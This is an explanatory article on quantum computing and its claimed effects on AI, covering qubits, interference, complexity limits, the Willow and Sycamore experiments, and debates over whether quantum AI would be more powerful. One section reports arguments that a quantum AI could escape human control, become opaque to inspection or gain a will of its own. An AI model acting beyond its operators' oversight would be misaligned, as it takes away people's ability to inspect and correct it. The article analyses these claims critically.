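# Quantum computing and the power and controllability of artificial intelligence

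## What a quantum computer does, and what is claimed about AI

A quantum computer calculates with quantum states, which physicists use to describe atoms, electrons and light. Ordinary computers, called classical computers, store everything in bits that are each either 0 or 1. For a few kinds of problem, including factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, researchers know quantum methods that need far fewer steps than any known classical method. For many others, they know of little or no gain. In *Before we start on quantum*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a one-line explanation for a child, saying that quantum computing speeds up certain tasks dramatically and "doesn't really help with others".

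Some physicists, technologists and futurists believe that artificial intelligence would be among the technologies to gain most from quantum computing. Some of them add that an AI with a quantum computer would escape human control, though there is also an argument that it would be tied more closely to whoever runs the machine. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of how quantum computers work and what AI systems spend their time computing, which takes a little arithmetic but no physics.

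### Qubits, amplitudes and measurement

*Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), a course Watrous wrote for IBM, starts with someone who flips a fair coin and covers it with a hand. Two numbers describe what that person knows: 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Such numbers are never negative, and they add up to 1. If the person lifts the hand and sees tails, the numbers become 0 for heads and 1 for tails. If the person looks again, the coin still shows tails.

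A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, also takes two numbers to describe, called amplitudes, one for the outcome 0 and one for the outcome 1. The square of an amplitude is the probability of seeing that outcome, so the squares add up to 1. A qubit with amplitude 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 gives 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64. If both amplitudes differ from zero, the qubit is in a superposition. Measuring the qubit gives a single 0 or 1 and ends the superposition, leaving the qubit in the state that matches the result. Later measurements of that qubit can't recover the original amplitudes.

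Unlike a coin's probabilities, amplitudes can be negative. (In general they are complex numbers, as Klusch, Lässig and colleagues (2024) explain in *Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, but positive and negative numbers are enough for everything below.) A qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and −0.8 has the same odds as the one above, but it is in a different state, and further operations can reveal the difference.

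These operations are called gates. A gate changes the amplitudes of one or more qubits while keeping the sum of the squares at 1. Every gate has an inverse, a gate that undoes it. A quantum program is a sequence of gates with a measurement at the end.

### Interference in one small example

The Hadamard gate acts on a single qubit. It turns a definite 0 into a state with amplitude 1/√2 for both 0 and 1, and a definite 1 into a state with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. In both cases, measuring the qubit immediately afterwards gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, because the square of either amplitude is 1/2.

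If we start from 0 and apply the gate twice without measuring in between, two routes lead to each final outcome, one through 0 in the middle and one through 1. The amplitude of a route is the product of the amplitudes of its steps.

| Route | Amplitude |
| --- | --- |
| 0 → 0 → 0 | 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 0 | 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2 |
| 0 → 0 → 1 | 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 1 | 1/√2 × (−1/√2) = −1/2 |

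The amplitude of an outcome is the sum of the amplitudes of the routes to it. This sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for outcome 0 and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for outcome 1. The final measurement therefore returns 0 every time, even though a single Hadamard gate would make 0 and 1 equally likely. The routes to 0 reinforce each other and the routes to 1 cancel, which physicists call interference.

A coin behaves differently. Suppose that shaking the covered coin leaves it heads or tails with equal chance, whatever it was before. Two shakes give four routes, each with probability 1/4. None of these probabilities is negative, so they can't cancel, and the coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. Measuring the qubit between the two gates changes the outcome, because the second gate then starts from a definite 0 or 1. The final result is 0 only half the time, as with the coin.

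### Many qubits, and entanglement

Describing two qubits requires four amplitudes, one for each possible outcome (00, 01, 10 and 11). Each extra qubit doubles the number, so n qubits require 2ⁿ amplitudes. Thirty qubits require about a billion, and 300 require more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Most of these states cannot be described by giving each qubit its own state. For example, suppose two qubits start at 00, a Hadamard gate acts on the first, and then another gate flips the second if the first is 1. The result has amplitude 1/√2 for 00 and for 11, and zero for 01 and 10. If each qubit had its own state, the first would have amplitudes a for 0 and b for 1, and the second would have c for 0 and d for 1. The amplitude for 01 would be a × d, which has to be zero, so a or d would be zero. But then the amplitude for 00, a × c, or the amplitude for 11, b × d, would also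 be zero, when both are 1/√2. Qubits whose joint state cannot be separated in this way are called entangled.

Measuring one qubit of this pair tells the observer what a measurement of the other will give, however far away it is. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The vast world of quantum advantage*, point out that if both observers only check for 0 or 1, a pair of socks packed in advance would produce the same statistics. When the observers also choose among different kinds of measurement, entanglement can produce statistics that no objects prepared in advance like the socks could match (Bell's theorem). Even then, the observers can't use entanglement alone to send each other messages.

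### Why it does not try every answer and pick the best

Applying a Hadamard gate to each of n qubits, all starting at 0, gives all 2ⁿ bit strings the same amplitude. Further gates can then compute something for each string in the superposition, such as whether it solves a puzzle. This is the source of the popular picture of a computer that tries all the answers at once and reads off the right one. Aaronson, in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, treats this picture as the basic mistake from which the other popular mistakes follow.

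The difficulty is reading out the answer. Twenty qubits cover 1,048,576 strings. If one of them is the solution and all have equal amplitude, a measurement finds it about once in a million tries, the same rate as random guessing. The measurement also destroys the superposition, so the next try starts from the beginning.

A useful quantum algorithm has to make the routes to wrong answers cancel, as the second Hadamard gate did for the outcome 1, while the routes to the right answer add up. Its designer must arrange this without knowing which answer is right. Peter Shor did this for factoring in 1994 by turning the problem into one of finding the period of a repeating sequence, which interference is good at picking out. Grover's search algorithm still gives a smaller speedup for problems without such structure. Aaronson reports in the Quanta Magazine column that almost all experts expect no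 fast quantum solution for tasks like the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest tour of many cities).

He also warns against asking how many times faster a quantum computer is. A quantum speed-up is a reduction in the number of steps compared with the best known classical method, and its size depends on the size of the problem. A quadratic speed-up reduces a million steps to about a thousand. With an exponential speed-up, a step count that doubles with each extra bit of input might instead grow as the square of the number of bits. For small inputs, the quantum machine can easily be slower and more expensive than the classical one.

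### Limits on copying, reading and speed

**Copying.** The no-cloning theorem rules out any physical process that copies an unknown quantum state exactly. A copier would have to turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Because gates act on each part of a superposition and add the results, the copier would turn an equal superposition of 0 and 1 into an equal superposition of 00 and 11, which is the entangled pair from above. Two independent copies would instead have amplitude 1/2 for each of the four strings. *The Hidden Subgroup Problem*, a review of a family of quantum algorithms, shows more generally that one process can copy two different states only if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Ordinary files are easy to copy because a measurement can always tell a 0 from a 1.

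Someone who knows the program can still run it again to prepare the same state. But Sevilla and Moreno (2019) note in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* that reconstructing an unknown state from repeated measurements takes a number of runs at least proportional to the number of amplitudes, which doubles with each added qubit.

Holevo's bound limits how much ordinary information can be read out of qubits. However a sender encodes a message in n qubits, and however the recipient measures them, the recipient gets at most n classical bits. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes but yield at most thirty bits. Huang and colleagues describe this as the second chapter of the textbook dashing the hopes that the first chapter raised. They add that the bound restricts the readout but leaves open what someone can compute before reading. In one communication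 task, deciding which of two specified families a very long list of numbers belongs to, about n qubits are enough where classical communication would take on the order of 2ⁿ bits.

**Speed.** Complexity theorists sort problems by how the time to solve them grows with input size n, and they call polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, efficient. BPP is the class of problems that a classical computer with access to random numbers can solve efficiently, with a small chance of error. BQP is the same for a quantum computer. EXP is the class of problems that a classical computer can solve in exponential time. It is known that BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ EXP, where ⊆ means "is contained in". This means that a quantum computer can efficiently solve any problem that a classical computer can solve efficiently, and that a classical computer can solve any problem in BQP if it has exponential time. Quantum computers can't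 compute anything that classical computers can't compute given enough time. Most researchers believe that BQP is strictly larger than BPP, but nobody has proved it.

### Physical qubits, logical qubits and errors

The description above assumes that the gates work. In real hardware, stray fields and heat disturb the qubits and in effect measure them too early, a process called decoherence, and the gates themselves are imprecise. *Entangled Frontiers* (He, 2026), a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives error rates of roughly 0.1 to 1.0 per cent for two-qubit gates on the most advanced superconducting processors. It estimates that useful chemistry or materials science would probably need a rate of around 0.0001 per cent. Errors accumulate, so at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a program of 1,000 gates runs without a fault a little over a third of the time, and a program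 of 10,000 gates about once in 20,000 attempts.

The remedy is to spread one qubit's information over several. A classical computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. The no-cloning theorem rules out copying a qubit this way, but a qubit with amplitudes a for 0 and b for 1 can be encoded as a three-qubit state with amplitudes a for 000 and b for 111. The machine can then check whether neighbouring qubits agree. Those checks show which qubit has flipped, if one has, and reveal nothing about a or b, so the superposition survives. The scheme fails only when at least two qubits flip together. If each flips independently with probability one in a thousand, this happens about three times in a million.

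Engineers call the hardware units physical qubits and the protected unit a logical qubit. Three physical qubits are too few in practice, because errors can also reverse the sign between two amplitudes and the checks are themselves faulty. Aaronson gives a range of dozens to thousands of physical qubits per logical qubit. Adding qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable only if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold. Above it, the extra qubits introduce more errors than they remove. Fault tolerance means running a long computation reliably by correcting errors faster than they accumulate. Shor's algorithm needs it at any size that would threaten real encryption.

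### What today's AI computes

Nearly all current AI runs on neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights, also called parameters), adds the products, and passes on a result that depends on the sum. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, observe that this is not fundamentally different from the perceptron of 1957. Computing the sums for a whole layer and many inputs at once is matrix multiplication, the multiplication of two large tables of numbers. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

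Training means adjusting the weights until the network predicts its training data well. The computer runs examples forward through the network, measures the error, and then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. The forward run takes about two operations per parameter per token and the backward run about four, so the usual estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation) is 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This rough estimate leaves out some of the computation for long inputs, and for models that use only part of their network on each token, only the active parameters count. Because developers usually increase the data along with the size of the network, the compute for one pass through the data grows roughly as the square of either, as Spiropulu and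 Neven also estimate. Ten trillion tokens of text are classical data and fill tens of terabytes of ordinary storage.

### The claims about AI

Spiropulu and Neven use "Quantum AI" to mean artificial intelligence with access to quantum computational resources. Such a system could run entirely on a quantum computer, or it could be a hybrid, in which a classical computer calls a quantum processor for particular subroutines. Sevilla and Moreno leave open which of the two an advanced AI would be. People make three separate claims about such systems, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

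**More powerful AI.** Spiropulu, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, and Neven, who founded Google's quantum AI laboratory, believe that AI with quantum resources will have capabilities out of reach for AI on classical hardware. They predict that AI will have become Quantum AI by its centenary, around the middle of the century. The legal scholar Mauritz Kop expects AI agents to become quantum-AI agents much sooner, within three to five years of his June 2025 essay *Quantum Event Horizon*, published on the European Commission website Futurium. "More powerful" can mean things such as cheaper training, better answers to particular mathematical problems, or new scientific data for classical AI to learn from, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

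**AI independent of its operators.** One source of this claim is Kop, who is concerned about oversight. Observing a quantum system changes it, so he expects the internal states of a quantum AI agent to be opaque. He also thinks that a person could not supervise each step taken by a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. His claim about military systems is more guarded. Investigators can at least partly reconstruct what a classical AI did by inspecting logs, freezing the model and replaying the scenario, but he says quantum processing might limit or remove those options.

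The other source is a theory of free will. Spiropulu and Neven argue that hardware governed by deterministic classical laws leaves no moment when a real choice could happen, and that adding random numbers doesn't help. They then describe a proposal, which one of them co-wrote, that conscious experience arises when a quantum state enters a superposition, and that agency can appear at that moment. They do not predict that machines will disobey. A reader who accepts the proposal might still conclude that a quantum computer could give an AI a will of its own, which is a much stronger claim than saying the AI would be hard for people to inspect.

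**AI more dependent on people.** Allen and Karlan, in *Quantum of Wisdom*, expect few people to have access to quantum computers at first, because the machines will be expensive and rare and are unlikely to reach desktop devices any time soon. They worry about who gets to test the technology, and Sevilla and Moreno ask whether concentrated access would affect how advanced AI develops. Neither pair argues that scarcity would keep an AI under control. That argument also requires that an AI that needs a rare machine would need the people who power, cool and repair it, and that they could refuse. If the AI were also impossible to inspect, its operators could switch it off at any time but could not tell whether they should.

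## The view that quantum computing will transform AI

Writers on the future of AI brought up quantum technology long before anyone had a useful quantum computer. They usually argued in general terms that AI needs ever more computing power and that quantum hardware might provide it. Spiropulu and Neven's 2026 essay in the journal *Daedalus* makes a much more detailed case and cites experiments for parts of it.

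### Early versions of the claim

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) argues that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom estimates the computing power of the human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second and asks when computers will match it. Quantum technology plays a small part in this argument. He mentions quantum transistors, which would be faster or more economical switches for ordinary circuits, and adds in a note that "maybe quantum computing" will matter in the longer term. He also assumes that the brain does not depend on quantum effects for high-level thought.

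In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, the philosophers Grabowska and Gunia (2024) write that Bostrom linked the development of superintelligence to computing power driven by quantum technology, which is a stronger claim than the one in his text. They also report that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in a 2013 essay, expected quantum computing to be one of several technologies behind the singularity, a point at which technological change would transform human life in unpredictable ways. According to them, Roman Yampolskiy predicted in 2018 that quantum computers would speed up the singularity's arrival. Grabowska and Gunia reject the idea themselves and give each man about a sentence. Because they overstate Bostrom's claim, those sentences are weak evidence of what Goertzel and Yampolskiy argued.

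In *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues (2020) cited an estimate that the compute behind leading AI results was doubling every 3.5 months, while the power of ordinary chips doubled every 18 months. They argued that graphics cards and other specialised chips could not satisfy exponential demand for long, but that quantum computing might. The "Holy Grail" of their title is a quantum algorithm that would replace the many repeated rounds of training, perhaps by performing them all in superposition. None of the methods they surveyed came close to this. They also pointed out that modern AI works best with very large amounts of data, and that quantum computers had extremely little memory.

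### Problems that classical AI cannot learn to solve

Spiropulu and Neven have a professional stake in the technology. Neven still leads the laboratory he founded at Google, and Spiropulu co-founded Bohr Quantum Technology, a start-up that works on quantum networks.

Spiropulu and Neven's broadest argument is that the most advanced AI systems will eventually use the richest set of operations that nature allows. Every computer has to represent information in matter, so the laws of physics determine which operations it can perform, and quantum physics permits operations that classical hardware lacks. This is a reason to expect some use of quantum hardware in the long run, but it doesn't show when that would happen or how many tasks would benefit enough to justify the cost.

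Spiropulu and Neven use factoring as an example of a task that classical AI probably can't learn. No one has found an efficient classical method in about fifty years of searching, and they take this as evidence that an AI without a quantum computer would fail too, because the compute needed to train and run it would grow exponentially with the length of the number. They estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer. They acknowledge that complexity theorists have not proved all the relationships this argument relies on.

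They also point out that example data can make a classical computer more powerful, since a program may learn from examples to solve a problem that it could not efficiently solve from scratch. So a task that is hard for an ordinary program may not be hard for machine learning. A quantum computer has a real advantage only on tasks that classical machines cannot do efficiently even with data.

Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy known quantum algorithms that scale better than classical ones, and they expect many more. They also cite a recent XPRIZE competition for useful quantum algorithms that drew 320 entries. These figures show considerable interest, but a competition entry is only a proposal. Factoring is also a narrow skill. A classical AI could send a factoring problem to a quantum computer, much as it sends arithmetic to a calculator, without getting better at writing or planning.

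Optimisation, which means finding the best of a huge number of combinations, as in scheduling, engineering design or finance, would be a broader gain. The time needed to find the best solution often grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and even a good approximation can take too long. Spiropulu and Neven say that for many classes of problem a quantum computer can reach a solution of the same quality in quadratically fewer steps, and sometimes in exponentially fewer. An AI system that could get these solutions would be more valuable than an otherwise equal system that could not.

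They extend the point to games. Choosing a move is a kind of optimisation, so they think it plausible that a Quantum AI would one day beat a purely classical AI at chess or Go, though they cite no match or simulation to support this. They also note that players who share entangled qubits can coordinate in ways that ordinary shared information does not allow, and give bridge and simultaneous trades on distant stock exchanges as examples.

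### Training data from simulated molecules and materials

A quantum computer could also help AI by producing training data, without running any part of the AI itself. Chemists already train neural networks on calculations of how electrons behave in molecules. The trained network is much faster than the original calculation, but its training data limits its accuracy. Classical calculations are less reliable when electrons interact strongly. If a quantum computer did the calculations for those cases, a classical network could be trained on more accurate data.

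This is perhaps the most practical of the essay's proposals, because it suits what quantum computers are good at. The input is a description of a molecule and the output is a modest set of numbers, so nobody has to load large collections of text or images. Spiropulu and Neven compare the quantum computer to a programmable physics or chemistry laboratory for experiments that are difficult or impossible elsewhere.

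Proteins are one of Spiropulu and Neven's examples. AI systems such as AlphaFold learned to predict how proteins fold from the Protein Data Bank, which took fifty years to assemble. Data are still scarce for proteins attached to a membrane or to another molecule, partly because magnetic resonance, one of the main ways of studying molecular structure, often fails on them. Another example comes from fusion research, where physicists need to know how a dense plasma slows a fast alpha particle. The necessary temperatures and pressures resemble those in Jupiter's core, and the experiments last at most a few billionths of a second. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that one second of such data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

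Proponents concede that classical methods can sometimes approximate the static properties of a molecule in its lowest energy state. Their case is stronger for dynamics, meaning how a quantum system changes over time.

### The Willow experiment

For quantum dynamics, they rely on an experiment with Google's Willow chip, which had 105 qubits, 103 of them working. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2025) reports measurements of out-of-time-order correlators, which track how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system.

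The basic measurement runs a circuit of random gates forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards, and then checks a second qubit some distance away. The second qubit returns to its starting state unless the disturbance has spread to it, in which case the return is imperfect by an amount that depends on the details of the circuit. The team also ran a harder version that goes forwards and backwards twice, with an operation on the second qubit in between. More routes can then interfere, which makes the result harder to calculate classically.

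Running a circuit backwards preserves a signal that would otherwise fade. The typical variation between circuits was still above 0.01 after twenty cycles of gates, whereas without the backward run it fell below 0.01 after nine.

The researchers first tested circuits of 40 qubits, which a large classical computer could still simulate exactly. They reported accuracy as a signal-to-noise ratio, which converts into a correlation with the exact answers. For the part of the harder measurement that comes from interference, the correlation was about 0.97 for the quantum chip and about 0.59 for a classical approximation. But on the basic measurement, the same approximation, running for six days per circuit on one graphics processor, was as accurate as the chip.

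The team then moved to 65 qubits. The chip took 2.1 hours per circuit, and they estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need about 3.2 years, roughly 13,000 times as long. They had no exact answers to compare with at this size, so they extrapolated from the smaller circuits and projected a signal-to-noise ratio between 2 and 3, or a correlation of roughly 0.88 to 0.94. The Frontier estimate is based on the best classical methods they knew of, and someone could still find a faster one.

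The same paper includes a small learning task. The team took a 34-qubit circuit in which one setting of a single gate was unknown. They had target data from 20 versions of the circuit, ran the chip with different values for the setting, and compared the results with the target data. The match was best at the correct value. The idea is that the target data could one day come from a real molecule or solid, and the comparison would reveal how strongly its parts interact.

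Spiropulu and Neven call this the first known AI-relevant algorithm on which a quantum computer outperformed classical supercomputers. This description combines two separate results from the experiment. The advantage over supercomputers came from measuring 65-qubit random circuits. The learning task used circuits small enough to simulate classically, and a classical simulation supplied the target data. Google Quantum AI and Collaborators describe the random circuits in the learning task as a toy model. Nobody trained an AI model on the results. The experiment does support the claim that quantum chips can produce data that classical machines would struggle to produce, which is a precondition for using such data in training.

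Researchers have made some progress towards real molecules. Spiropulu and Neven report that Google and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used related measurements of nuclear spins to find geometric details of small organic molecules. They hope to extend the method to proteins.

### Learning directly from quantum sensors

When an ordinary scientific instrument measures a quantum state, it records the result as classical data and discards most of the information in the state. Spiropulu and Neven imagine sensors in which incoming particles or fields act directly on qubits, so that a quantum computer could process the state before anyone measures it. They suggest uses in the search for dark matter and in detectors at future particle colliders.

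The evidence for this idea is both mathematical and experimental. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science* in 2022) compares two ways of learning about an unknown n-qubit state. In both, each run of the experiment produces a new copy of the state. In a conventional experiment, researchers measure each copy separately and analyse the results on a classical computer. In a "quantum-enhanced" experiment, a quantum memory stores one copy until the next arrives, and a quantum computer then measures both together.

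In their main test, the state contained a hidden pattern that assigned each qubit one of three basic measurements, X, Y or Z (Z is the usual check for 0 or 1), or left the qubit out. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. Anyone who measured the right pattern and multiplied the results would get the same product about 97.5 per cent of the time. Any other pattern would give +1 or −1 with equal probability. For 20 qubits there are about a trillion possible patterns, and the learner had to finish measuring before hearing which ones to consider.

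Measuring a qubit in the X way destroys what the Z way would have shown, so a learner who measures copies separately has to guess in advance which measurements will be useful. Measuring two copies together avoids this problem if the learner checks only whether the products from the two copies agree. X and Z conflict because applying them in the opposite order introduces a minus sign, but when they act on both copies, the two minus signs cancel. One joint measurement can then test the agreement for every pattern. The products agree about 95 per cent of the time for the right pattern and half the time for a wrong one.

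Huang and colleagues proved that, for this kind of task, a conventional learner needs a number of experiments that grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ, while a learner with quantum memory needs only a constant number. Extra classical computing power cannot close the gap, because the separate measurements never collect the required information. They also proved exponential gaps for finding the main component of a noisy quantum state and for learning to predict the output of a physical process.

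They tried the hidden-pattern task on Google's Sycamore processor with up to 40 qubits, half for the unknown state and half for the memory. After the measurements, the learner had to pick the real pattern from two options. In the quantum-enhanced experiments, a classical neural network made the choice. It was trained on simulations of fewer than eight qubits and then given real data from systems of eight to twenty. The conventional strategy could not reach 70 per cent accuracy with 5,000 experiments once the system had ten or more qubits. The quantum-enhanced strategy reached it with far fewer experiments than even the best possible conventional strategy would need, despite qubit readout errors of 3 to 7 per cent.

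The team also tested whether a program could sort unknown quantum processes by whether they had a symmetry under time reversal. For each process, the program had data from either 500 quantum-enhanced runs, each using the process twice, or 1,000 conventional runs, each using it once. Without any labelled examples, the program cleanly separated the two groups using the quantum-enhanced data but found no separation using the conventional data.

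These are strong results for a particular kind of learning. In both tests the machine learning was classical, and the gain came from collecting better data. That gain requires a quantum state that nobody has measured yet. Books, photographs and computer code are already classical records, so the theorems give no reason to expect a language model to learn from them with fewer examples.

The experiment also lacked a real sensor, so the researchers "planted" the unknown states inside the processor. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that practical use would need sensors with entangled probes and a way to transfer the sensors' quantum states into the computer without destroying them. Google has funded research on that transfer.

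### Memory, communication and the cost of training

Most of today's AI learns from ordinary data, so Spiropulu and Neven must address the limit on how much information can go into or come out of a set of qubits. They acknowledge that this limit has led many people to expect quantum computers to suit problems with little data and a lot of calculation.

They answer that some tasks need only a short result from a large body of data. They cite mathematical results in which quantum states greatly reduce the memory or communication a task requires. For some problems about networks, quantum algorithms need exponentially less memory than any classical algorithm. Other results show similar reductions when several machines share the work of training or running certain neural networks. A recent technique called quantum oracle sketching processes a stream of ordinary data without storing it. Spiropulu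 and Neven note that training a model such as Google's Gemini involves several distant data centres exchanging information, and suggest that quantum communication could ease this bottleneck. They do not show that these reductions apply to such a model.

Their last practical argument is that AI progressed mainly because hardware became exponentially more powerful, and the costs of chips and electricity are now rising steeply. They estimate that training a large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a nuclear power plant produces in ten hours. A proposed quantum algorithm would train certain neural networks exponentially faster than classical methods, in a number of steps that barely grows with the size of the dataset.

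That algorithm needs quantum random access memory, or QRAM, a device that would let a quantum computer look up stored data in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven call large-scale QRAM "still aspirational" and say researchers do not yet know how to build a fast version that corrects its errors at a reasonable cost. The promise of cheaper training therefore depends on hardware that is much further from existing machines than the chips in the two Google experiments.

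### The authors' own caveats

A table in Spiropulu and Neven lists quantum algorithms alongside common machine learning tasks. The version below is simplified and combines two entries. An oracle here is the subroutine an algorithm calls to look up data or check a possible answer.

| Task | Possible quantum advantage | Caveat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model | Faster progress and fewer dead ends | Gains beyond quadratic established only for very specific optimisation problems |
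| Generating images and other patterns | More expressive models and better samples | Practical advantage not yet established |
| Classification | Use of features that classical computers cannot calculate | Advantage on real data still to be shown; data must be encoded |
| Linear regression | Exponential speed-up | Cost of moving data in and out; works well only for suitable matrices |
| Dimensionality reduction (summarising data with fewer variables) | Exponential speed-up | Cost of moving data in and out |
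| Searching data and finding anomalies | Quadratic speed-up | Cost of the oracle; the gain appears only in long computations |
| Matching patterns by finding a hidden shift | Faster than any polynomial speed-up | Unclear whether the problem occurs naturally |

Both exponential speed-ups in the table come with a caveat about data handling. It is also uncertain whether anyone has the problem that the pattern-matching algorithm solves.

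Researchers have also proposed a quantum version of nearly every popular machine learning method. Spiropulu and Neven write that "we don't know yet" whether the theoretical advantages of these versions will matter in practice. They explain that machine learning advances mostly by trial and error. Classical neural networks came from experiment, and theorists still can't fully explain why they work so well. Quantum versions will need the same testing, which has to wait for quantum computers that can handle datasets of a practical size.

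People who hold this view are optimistic about building useful quantum computers partly because AI is already helping. AlphaQubit, a neural network from Google, identifies errors in quantum hardware more accurately than the best methods designed by people. Google also uses machine learning in work on chip design. This could help useful quantum computers arrive sooner, but it isn't evidence that quantum computing helps AI.

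### Zhao's forecast

Haimeng Zhao, first author of the paper on quantum oracle sketching, made a bolder forecast in 2026. In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a Quantum Frontiers blog post about that work, he looked forward to "quantum-enhanced AI overpowering classical AI". He first conceded much of the sceptics' starting point, writing that conclusive evidence of a large quantum advantage in real applications was still confined to a few niches, and that everyday data have no obvious reason to contain the special structure that quantum algorithms usually exploit.

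Zhao's confidence comes from proofs that a small quantum computer can do certain classification and data-reduction tasks for which a classical machine would need exponentially more memory. He says explicitly that the results do not yet imply immediate usefulness for generative AI such as large language models. Neven co-authored the paper with him and also co-authored the papers reporting the Sycamore and Willow experiments, so much of the evidence for this view comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

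Zhao's larger hope rests on a comparison with the history of AI. Before deep learning, researchers relied on methods they could analyse mathematically, because they lacked the computing power to try out large models. He thinks quantum AI is at a similar stage, and that free experimentation on large, error-corrected machines could lead to methods nobody can now foresee. The comparison gives a reason to build the machines, but it doesn't show that the experiments will succeed, since many machine learning ideas from the same period never had success comparable to deep learning's.

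## The view that quantum computers will add little to AI

Many people who doubt that quantum computing will transform AI are optimistic about quantum computers. Aaronson, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* (December 2025), wrote that the year's hardware results had led him to take companies' plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. But he put machine learning at the end of his list of applications, after simulating physics and chemistry and after breaking encryption. He expected "modest benefits" there, and thought it would probably be a while before they gave quantum computers a practical advantage. He also saw almost no overlap between the companies working on the real technical problems and those courting investors with claims that quantum computers will revolutionise optimisation, machine learning and finance.

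The arguments for expecting little come from philosophers, from writers on AI safety and from the quantum laboratories themselves.

### Hypercomputation

Grabowska and Gunia criticise the idea that quantum computers could perform hypercomputation, which means computing something that no Turing machine can. They think this idea lies behind much of the excitement. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of instructions. It is very slow, but most computer scientists believe that it can carry out any procedure that can be written as step-by-step instructions.

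It still cannot answer some well-defined questions. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong. Therefore, no program can solve the halting problem correctly in every case.

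Quantum computers can't solve the halting problem. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and time, so it can simulate a quantum computer by listing all the amplitudes and updating them at every gate. If a quantum computer could solve the halting problem, a Turing machine could too, and Turing proved that impossible.

Some proposals for quantum hypercomputation rely on the fact that an amplitude can have infinitely many digits, which seems to let a single qubit hold unlimited information. Grabowska and Gunia respond that nobody can read those digits out, and that physics appears to limit how much information a finite region of space can hold. They cite the mathematician Martin Davis, who pointed out that claims of hypercomputation usually assume something infinite from the start, such as infinite memory or infinitely precise measurement.

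From there, they argue about superintelligence roughly as follows:

1. People who predict that superintelligence will come from runaway technological growth expect growing computing power to produce it.
2. Classical machines face two barriers. No Turing machine can solve certain problems at all, and others would take it impossibly long.
3. To bring about superintelligence in this way, quantum computers would have to break through both barriers.
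4. They can't break through the first. Most researchers also doubt that they could efficiently solve the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a classical computer can check quickly.

Grabowska and Gunia then consider two other routes to general intelligence. Quantum computers might speed up existing AI algorithms, but Grabowska and Gunia see no sign that faster versions would amount to general intelligence. A quantum computer would also be a natural place to build a mind if the mind depends on quantum effects, but they find no good evidence that it does.

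### A machine that computes nothing new can still matter

The third step is the weak one, because the same reasoning would imply that faster chips have contributed nothing to AI. A Turing machine could do everything that a modern AI chip does. A computer that performed a million operations per second would produce the same network, but the earlier example of a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations would take it about 190 billion years, roughly fourteen times the age of the universe.

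Grabowska and Gunia even list a kind of superintelligence that needs no hypercomputation. This is Bostrom's "speed superintelligence", a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. If a Turing machine can do what a human intellect does, building such a system only requires making the machine fast enough.

Grabowska and Gunia's point about NP does concern speed, so it is more relevant. But they overstate it by writing that BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers solve efficiently, does not overlap with NP. Factoring belongs to both, since Shor's algorithm can find the factors efficiently and anyone can check them by multiplying. It is also unclear why a superintelligence would need exact solutions to the hardest NP problems, when humans don't have them. Grabowska and Gunia cite research suggesting that the human mind looks for satisfactory solutions rather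 than the best ones.

The paper also uses "quantum supremacy" to mean crossing these barriers, and concludes that this does not appear feasible. The term usually means that a quantum computer performs some task that classical computers cannot practically perform. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Google Quantum AI, dates the first such result to 2019.

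Spiropulu and Neven expect quantum AI to gain from fewer steps, less memory and better data. The case against hypercomputation is sound, but it does not rule out any of these gains. It refutes only the view that a quantum computer would give an AI powers beyond all computation, which Spiropulu and Neven do not hold.

### Quantum minds, and what more compute did for AI

The best-known theory of a quantum mind comes from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. They hold that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, and that no algorithm can reproduce these processes. Grabowska and Gunia repeat two common objections. The brain is warm and wet, which should destroy any delicate quantum state before it could affect thinking. And people are bad at the tasks that suit quantum computers, such as factoring. If these objections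 hold, an AI doesn't need quantum hardware to be intelligent, though it could still benefit from such hardware, as it does from chips that have no counterpart in the brain.

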